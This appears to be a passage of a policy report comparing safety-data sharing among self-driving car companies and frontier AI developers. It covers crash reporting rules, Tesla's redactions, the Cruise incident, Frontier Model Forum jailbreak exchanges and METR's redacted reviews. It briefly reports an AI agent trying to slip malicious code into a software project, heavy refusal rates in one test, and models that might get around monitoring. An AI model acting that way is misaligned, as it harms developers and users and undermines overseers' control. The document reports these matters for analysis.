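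Some of this duplication would exist even if companies shared their data. A company has to test its own software in its own cars on public roads, and a rival's recordings can't replace that. Many of the test cars passing each other in the Bay Area were probably testing software as well as collecting data. The motive for moving labeling in-house is also unclear. The manager who described the move spoke of a big push to keep the data in-house, which suggests a desire for control, but she attributed the choice of an all-American team to quality, speed and safety.

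The cost of the business better explains why some companies disappeared. Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, even though it had been one of the first to publish a dataset. General Motors (GM) stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, little more than a year after a serious crash led California to suspend Cruise's permits. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Shared data might have reduced these costs, but the owners would still have had to pay for engineers, vehicles and years of testing before making a profit.

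Newer entrants also need a great deal of capital. Waabi, a self-driving truck company, raised $1 billion to expand into robotaxis, including $250 million that Uber committed subject to milestones, according to Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* (2026). Many companies have divided up the work because of the cost. S&P Global counts more than 25 companies that have agreements with Uber across robotaxis, freight and delivery.

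In one such partnership, Lucid makes the cars, Nuro supplies the self-driving technology and Uber plans to deploy at least 20,000 vehicles over six years. Gil (2026) reports in *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that Uber also agreed to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the two companies. So the industry has not simply become a few companies that do everything. Capital cost explains the closures and partnerships fairly well, but it can't explain why developers that share the cost of cars and customers don't also save money by pooling their crash records. Competitive fear and liability still explain that better.

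Differences in hardware could be another reason for separate fleets. If companies use different sensors and mount them in different places, one company's recordings may be of little use to another. But then companies would also have less to fear from a rival training on their data, and the main competitive risk would be leaked design knowledge. Recordings do seem to be useful across companies to some extent. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA driving model on rare-event data from both NVIDIA and Waymo, then testing it in simulated work zones and other difficult situations. This shows that developers can combine data from different fleets, though it doesn't show that borrowed data is as useful as their own.

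Uber is now trying to persuade the industry to use a common source of driving recordings. It stopped developing its own self-driving cars after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018, and sold the division two years later. In January 2026 it launched AV Labs, a team that collects data on rare driving situations (Awan, 2026, *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data*). TechCrunch's *Uber launches an 'AV Labs' division to gather driving data* reports that the size of a developer's fleet limits how much it can record, and that no partner had yet signed a contract.

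Uber's data-collection project began with a single car, according to Hawkins's *Uber is deploying its own self-driving cars again, just not as robotaxis*. Uber later announced plans for 500 sensor-equipped cars in 2026 to serve partners including Waymo, Avride and WeRide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. It also told CBS News that it would start another data-collection effort with its 50,000 fleet partners, which own vehicles and manage drivers (*Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars*).

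If the plan works, it will reduce the duplication that the interviewees complained about. It will do less to help companies share failures, because Uber's cars record the road and not what goes wrong inside Waymo's software. That limit also makes the plan easier for a developer to accept, since it could reveal much less design knowledge than an exchange of crash records. Waymo can receive Uber's recordings without revealing how it labels its own data or where its system fails.

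Uber is also becoming less neutral. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber would own thousands of robotaxis in specific cities under recent deals, and that it was unclear whether Waymo would start to see Uber as more of a rival. In November 2026, Uber, Nuro and Lucid began testing without safety drivers in the Bay Area, with a commercial launch planned for early 2027. Waymo would then have a new reason for caution, because asking Uber for more recordings of a particular situation could reveal to a competitor where Waymo's software is weak.

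## Disengagement and crash reports that the law requires

Self-driving car companies rarely share safety data with one another, but they do give some to governments. Since 2014, California has required companies that test these cars to report crashes, and the federal government has collected its own crash reports since 2021. Every company has to answer the same questions, and each then decides how much to ask the authorities to keep confidential. These reports therefore make the companies' motives easier to compare than voluntary releases do.

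### California's disengagement reports

Until April 2026, a company testing self-driving cars in California had to report its disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. Each report gave the miles driven in autonomous mode and listed every disengagement with its cause. The DMV posted the reports online, and journalists used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

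The legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than the everyday one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. In a car with a test driver, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. In a car without a test driver, it counted if safety required someone to deactivate the system. Taking over to go to lunch did not count. The company itself decided whether safety had required a takeover, which was often a matter of judgment.

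Suppose companies A and B use identical software, which needs a human to take over once every 1,000 miles on city streets and once every 10,000 miles on freeways. Each drives 100,000 miles. Company A reports every takeover, including 109 that its drivers made as a precaution. Company B replays its takeovers in a simulator and reports only the ten in which the car would have hit something.

| | Company A | Company B |
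|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Freeway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Takeovers that safety required | 91 | 19 |
| Miles per required takeover | 1,099 | 5,263 |
| Disengagements reported | 200 | 10 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 500 | 10,000 |

The choice of roads alone makes B look almost five times as good as A, and the difference in definitions raises the ratio to 20. Even if B's software were twice as bad and it reported 20 of 38 necessary takeovers, its figure would be 5,000 miles, ten times A's. The ranking also gave companies a reason to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous.

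In 2020, Cruise and Waymo both criticized the measure, even though they ranked near the top at the time. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, attacked it in an essay called *The Disengagement Myth*, and Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

The disengagement reports also revealed less about a company as it moved from testing to carrying customers. The California DMV did not require them for driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. All permit holders together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the only company then running a driverless service under a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and its trips under that permit produced no disengagement reports.

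### What replaced them in 2026

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV stopped requiring disengagement reports, almost two years after it had published its first draft of the change. Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the reports that companies must file instead. Companies testing cars report miles traveled and hard braking every month. Companies whose test cars have drivers also report system failures that made a driver take over. Companies running driverless cars report *immobilizations*, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Companies with deployment permits now have to report their miles too, every quarter. The first monthly reports were due in August and the first quarterly ones in September.

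A hard-braking event is one in which the car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This physical definition leaves companies much less room for interpretation, although cars tested on quiet roads will still brake hard less often. Companies also have to report what kind of object the system identified as the reason for braking. System failures remain more open to judgment, because the category covers malfunctions that keep the system from driving "reliably".

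The rule on immobilizations fills a large gap in the old reports, which missed robotaxis that got stuck without crashing or handing control to a test driver. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The DMV had been learning of such events from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

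California now also requires crash reports under every type of permit, in the same format as the federal ones. Companies will have to keep filing them with the state even if the federal government stops asking for them.

### The federal order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) made carmakers and self-driving companies report crashes so that the agency could find defects and pursue recalls. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

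The crash-reporting rule covers self-driving systems and *Level 2* driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed while a human stays alert. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system switched itself off just before impact.

| System | What triggers a report | Deadline |
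|---|---|---|
| Self-driving or Level 2 | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
| Self-driving only | A tow truck removes a vehicle | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
| Self-driving only | Any other crash likely to cost over $1,000, or a cheaper one in which the car hit something or was the only vehicle | The 15th of the next month |

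The 2025 amendment relaxed several rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Before then, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, file an update on the tenth day, report even trivial bumps, and send in a form every month even if nothing had happened. They must still update a report on a serious crash when they learn something important. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

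The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash, which gives it little reason to look for crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but hadn't designed the collection to transmit crash data. It learned of one death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to report any crash they have the technical means to detect.

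The form asks about details such as the car's movement before the crash, the damage, the worst injury and what recordings exist. NHTSA publishes most of the answers, but companies may claim that three of them are *confidential business information*, meaning material that a firm gives to an authority and asks it not to publish. These are the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its *operational design domain* (the roads and conditions the company designed it for), and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA limits claims to these three because it considers the other kinds of information already widely available through police records and crash databases. To hide part of a narrative, a company brackets the words and sends a separate letter justifying the claim. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow.

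### How Tesla and its rivals used the confidentiality option

Tesla redacted the entire narrative of every robotaxi crash for most of a year, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility and the other operators published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. For driver assistance, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* finds that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and has redacted 99.9% of the narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Electrek openly criticizes Tesla's secrecy, but it took these counts from NHTSA's public files.

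The redacted text can be important for safety. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, which any company whose cars might stop in the same way would want to know.

Tesla says it is secretive because of competition. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about eight crashes, Tesla told NHTSA that releasing the information would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing how its software works, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. In an earlier letter, Tesla said disclosure would give competitors an unfair advantage. Both letters accompanied separate submissions to NHTSA, which may have contained much more than a crash form does.

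Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the hidden fields, and that Tesla argued in court that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked. A federal judge mostly agreed, finding that releasing the version data and the narratives would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge did not think NHTSA had shown this for the operational design domain.

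The argument for keeping software versions confidential is plausible, because a rival that could match crashes to updates might learn which changes had helped. The argument is less convincing for crash narratives. Waymo would have a lot to lose if they revealed much, yet it publishes its own. In May 2026, about a month after the ruling, Tesla released the narratives of all 17 robotaxi crashes.

In six of the 17 crashes, the Tesla was stationary when someone else ran into it. In two others, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade. Hiding these details probably hurt Tesla's reputation. In February, Fortune called a 17 mph collision with a fixed object perhaps the most damning of the crashes, but according to the narrative, uneven pavement punctured a tire and the car touched a curb while pulling over. A company choosing which details to keep from rivals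 or journalists would probably have released that account much earlier, so redacting everything looks more like a standing legal policy.

Tesla still redacts the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports, and fear of lawsuits could explain why it treats them differently. These crashes have killed people, and Tesla says the human driver is responsible, which a detailed account might undermine. But Ford and General Motors face similar claims and redact almost nothing, although they also report far fewer crashes. NHTSA has also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection.

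### Waymo's suit against the California DMV

Waymo has also fought to keep other kinds of safety information secret. In early 2021 it applied to the DMV for a deployment permit and marked parts of its application and its answers to follow-up questions as confidential. That October someone asked for the file under California's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted copy, the requester objected, and in January 2022 the DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it. Waymo gave up some of the redactions and sued over the rest. The remaining redactions covered descriptions of crashes and of how its cars handle emergencies, according to Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*.

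Waymo argued that the file would show competitors how it designed and ran its cars. The Trucker reports that Waymo also warned of a "chilling effect across the industry", saying companies would be reluctant to invest in California if the state released their secrets.

The Superior Court of California, County of Sacramento, granted Waymo a preliminary injunction on 22 February 2022 in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). The court relied on Waymo's detailed declarations and found no evidence that the secrecy concealed fraud or would cause injustice. The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) calls a key factor. Because nobody argued the other side, the ruling is weak evidence that the redacted passages would have helped a rival.

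Waymo's conduct is better evidence. It gave the DMV the full file and went to court only to keep it from everyone else, which is roughly what we would expect from a company that feared its competitors. It also withdrew some redactions, so it apparently didn't value all of them equally. Waymo was probably more worried about revealing how it analyzes crashes, since it publishes accounts of them in the federal database, though embarrassment over the public seeing the file's crash descriptions could also have played a part.

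### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later accused them of showing a video that ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had interfered, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

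The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. These penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small amount for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it never regained permission to operate without a driver.

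Competitive fear is a poor explanation for why Cruise withheld from regulators the fact that its car had dragged a woman. The regulators were not its competitors, and the fact revealed little about the car's design. But the regulators could close Cruise's business. They had approved round-the-clock paid service in August 2023, and within days Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV then persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, so the company had good reason to fear the consequences of another serious incident.

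Quinn Emanuel described an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators at Cruise and said its leaders had focused on correcting news reports that blamed the company for the original collision. This suggests that Cruise feared regulators and worried about its reputation. Rivalry may have contributed indirectly, since a suspension would hurt Cruise more while Waymo was expanding in the same city, but that is different from fearing that Waymo would use the data.

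At the time, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. Since April 2026 it can also limit a company's fleet, hours or area, or require a human in the car. A company that expects a proportionate response to a bad crash has less reason to hide it, as long as the penalty for hiding it stays severe.

### The miles that only Waymo publishes

Crash counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven. On 23 July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported that no federal rule requires companies to disclose their mileage and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can work out how often the other companies' vehicles crash.

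*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much cleaning the federal crash data needs. The researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of redundant records, and discarded others because, for example, the driving system was off or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, so the researchers estimated which of the 736 an ordinary driver would have reported. Only 22% qualified. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox and 10 involved other companies.

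Those counts can't show whether Zoox is safer than Waymo or just drives less. The researchers could calculate a rate for Waymo, which had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. They found that Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same places and had 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall estimate depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report, but the gap is large enough that modest errors wouldn't reverse it.

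Waymo (2025) publishes data files that give its driverless miles by location, match its crashes to the federal reports, and compare its collision rates with a human benchmark. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, Waymo now has more than 220 million driverless miles and says it has had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had.

A record like that is good advertising, which probably explains much of Waymo's openness. Its rivals haven't followed, though economic theory predicts that they would. Once the best company publishes, customers should assume the worst of those that don't, so the second-best company should publish to distinguish itself, and so on. Some rivals may have poor records, but a small company could also have a good record and too few miles to prove it, or might not want competitors to know how much it is driving and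 where.

Waymo also supports IIHS's call for stronger reporting rules, including compulsory reporting of mileage. Such a rule would bind Waymo even if its record got worse, so its support is better evidence of a commitment to openness than its own publications are. Still, this is an easy position for the company with the best numbers. Publishing miles and crash rates also reveals little design knowledge, since rivals can't use them to improve their software. That fits with the 2022 lawsuit, in which Waymo protected the explanations behind its results.

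California's new mileage reports should help show whether the others had something to hide, at least for driving there. Regulators can also make data reporting a condition of permission to operate. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to run a commercial robotaxi with no manual controls, on condition that it keep reporting data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

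### What rivals can learn from compulsory reports

Without the reporting laws, there would be no public count of self-driving crashes. Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths, according to the California State Assembly. Between 2018 and 2022, 58% of the self-driving crashes reported in California were rear-end collisions, which suggests that human drivers don't expect these cars to brake when they do.

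Some reports have led to repairs. NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023 after complaints about sudden braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled and corrected its software. When a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, investigators found that tiny rounding errors had caused the system to miscalculate the car's location. The system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai fixed the code and recalled the three affected vehicles. Any competitor could read the explanation and check its own software for the same error.

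But that explanation came from an investigation, and most crashes aren't investigated. Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed the industry's engineers, note that the reports companies must file seldom capture the underlying causes. Even an unredacted narrative usually describes only what happened on the road. According to one that Tesla released, its robotaxi turned left into a parking lot and touched a metal chain. Another developer could add chains to its tests, but it wouldn't know whether Tesla's cameras had missed the chain or its software had detected it but misjudged the gap.

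## What frontier AI developers share with each other and what they withhold

Self-driving car companies learn about each other's failures mainly from what regulators publish. Among frontier AI developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to warn one another privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing when it launched in July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the year before the signing working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what the exchange would cover and to establish legal protections. It also tried out some briefings, helping to notify researchers at the other companies about several *jailbreaks* (ways of getting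 a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and about reports OpenAI had published on people misusing its models. This information was easy to share because the two companies were making it public anyway.

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and the technical signs they leave. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

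Most of this is about what outsiders might do to a model or with it. Cases where a model misbehaves without being attacked fit less well. The Mythos 5 agent that tried to slip malicious code into a real software project in July 2026 might count as evidence of autonomy or hacking ability, but a monitoring failure or a mistake in a training run has no obvious place in the scheme. The Forum says the narrow scope is deliberate, arguing that well-defined categories bring together the teams working on a given problem and keep them from being overwhelmed by information they can't use.

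Under the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, a company may use the information it receives for only nine purposes, including detecting threats, preparing for incidents, testing models and writing internal safety policies. It may also change how it trains its models if the purpose is safety, for instance by generating artificial examples to correct a known safety gap. Waymo's license for its public driving data is stricter, because it lets rivals study the data but not use it to develop their cars. Forum members can apply a competitor's warning to their own products, which makes the warning much more useful.

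In the two-firm model, these limits should reduce both the rival's commercial gain (k) and the loss from leaked design knowledge (x), but how much depends on enforcement. A set of jailbreaks that helps a company train a safer model may also make its product more attractive, and the company that supplied the jailbreaks can't monitor its rival's training. The Forum says its legal and technical infrastructure allows secure, confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Its public documents don't explain how the infrastructure works, whether recipients learn which company sent a warning, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

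### Results that outsiders cannot check

The Frontier Model Forum reported its first results in February 2026. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests about biology or hacking that might come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it said the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member companies.

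Outsiders have to take the Forum's account of this sharing on trust, because it has not published the agreement, the number of items exchanged or each company's share of them. The account would read the same if one member had supplied nearly everything while five listened. Other members may be able to tell if a company stops contributing, but outsiders can't. The Forum also depends on its members for support, so it has an interest in describing their cooperation favorably.

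The Frontier Model Forum's plans are mildly encouraging. In February it intended to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and to build channels to governments where needed. It would have little reason to recruit more companies if its existing members were sending it nothing. But the public record is still thin. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates, most recently the May brief.

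Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the summer 2026 Hugging Face breach. An earlier private warning through the Forum could have let Anthropic start sooner, but neither company has mentioned one. This isn't strong evidence that the channel failed, because OpenAI may have understood its own incident only a few days before the public did.

### Distillation, where the rival is outside the group

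*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill someone else's by sending it a huge number of questions and collecting the answers. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in violation of their terms of service.

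Two months later, the Forum's director made the safety argument to a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) said that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use it to speed up their own AI development, and state-linked hackers could then use the resulting models against the United States. If the makers of a copied model release it openly, any criminal can use it without safeguards getting in the way.

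Both dangers are plausible, but the companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate here. A warning about suspicious accounts helps a rival defend its product while revealing little about how the sender built its own, so each company loses very little by sharing. The benefit each gets from a better-protected rival (g in the model) is also unusually large, because a cheap copy of any leading AI system would take customers from all three.

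Fear of a competitor outside the group seems to have encouraged AI developers to share with each other, so this exchange doesn't show that competitive fear is weak among them. Even then they have been cautious. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### Tests of each other's models

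In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and in August they published the results in parallel. Both relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their models so the other's tests could run properly.

Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, and that they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

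In this exercise, two direct competitors let each other test their models for failures and published their findings. That counts against the idea that fear of rivals or embarrassment rules out such sharing. But the models were already on sale, so each company could have run most of the tests without permission. Neither company shared unreleased models, training methods or records of internal incidents. The exercise mainly revealed what each company tests for, which rivals could learn from.

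On 1 August WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing services. It said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic seems to have worried more about helping a rival develop products than about embarrassment, since a competitor's safety tests are more likely to produce bad publicity than its programmers are.

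### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organization that could make developers report their own failures in a common form. By mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly called for a standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The three companies were already in talks on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

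OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been working together for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. He compared the effort to airlines helping one another with safety.

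Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new body's rules would cover pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

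In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December, the group still appeared to be in planning.

Several disputes remained open in September. Some members of the working group wanted the body to run its own tests in addition to those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 李's Chinese-language summary in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared the body would become a barrier to such competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organization would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create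 one just to respond to public concern.

A reporting standard would remove one reason OpenAI has given for not disclosing incidents, the lack of an agreed rule about when and how to do it. It would do less to reduce competitive fear. The companies have not said who would receive the reports or what would happen to a developer that failed to file them. Meta might hesitate to send details of its failures to a body that three of its competitors designed, and independent staff would only partly solve that problem. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which developers already trust with information they won't give each other.

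### What Anthropic removed from METR's findings

METR has had unusually deep access to Anthropic, and its reports show what the company will share with an outsider in confidence but not with the public. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material.

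METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact and withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

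This is the clearest case of a frontier developer giving competition as its reason for withholding evidence relevant to safety. The company's conduct fits that reason, since it showed the evidence to METR, which doesn't build competing models, but withheld it from the public, which includes competitors.

Embarrassment explains the redactions less well, because Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had by then crossed its own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had mainly been protecting its reputation, it would have tried harder to keep that conclusion out, though the agreement may not have allowed it to.

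The difference between two versions of Anthropic's August report is harder to attribute to competition. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But in that version Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

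A rival would gain little from knowing that the figure was 1.97, because the number reveals no method and any competitor would already assume that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. The figure would have been much more useful to readers trying to judge how close the company was to a limit. Anthropic may just have been summarizing loosely, but the risk of helping competitors is a weak reason to leave out that kind of uncertainty.

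The redactions are also limited as evidence because they cover the speed of Anthropic's research, which matters for safety but isn't an incident. Another developer might need the details of a failed safeguard to fix a flaw in its own models, but it doesn't need Anthropic's figures. The redactions show that competitive fear can keep safety-relevant evidence from the public, but they don't show that it also leads companies to withhold records of failures.

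An earlier review, which METR published on 20 October, comes closer to that question. It assessed another part of the August report, on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against human intentions in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

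Those examples would have made Anthropic look worse, so concern for its reputation is a serious possibility. Rivals could also have learned from them how its monitoring works, or attackers and misbehaving models could have learned how to get around it. METR's statements about the examples don't settle which of these concerns mattered most.

Anthropic has redacted its risk reports from the start. METR received both complete and redacted drafts of the first, a pilot report on the risk of models sabotaging their developer, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later sabotage report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). When METR examined the claims about automated research in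 Anthropic's February 2026 report, the company also supplied some results of its internal monitoring for signs of a speed-up and the questions from a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Five passages were missing in March and most of the best evidence was missing in November, but this does not establish a trend because METR was asking different questions. A report on sabotage has to explain why a model is unlikely to do harm, whereas assessing research speed requires examining the work that gives Anthropic its commercial lead.

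### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

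Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Neither account shows what the information was, so the motive can't be identified. If it revealed training methods, OpenAI could have been protecting itself from competitors. METR isn't a competitor, but information shared with it could still reach one. If it concerned failures, OpenAI might have worried more about its reputation or legal liability. The researchers might also have broken a reasonable rule for good reasons, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

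The dispute could still affect what OpenAI shares. Evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations with staff, who know which questions to ask and which documents exist. Employees who saw OpenAI dismiss three colleagues may wait for written permission before answering. That would slow the flow of information to METR whatever the reason for the dismissals, even if OpenAI wanted the cooperation to continue.

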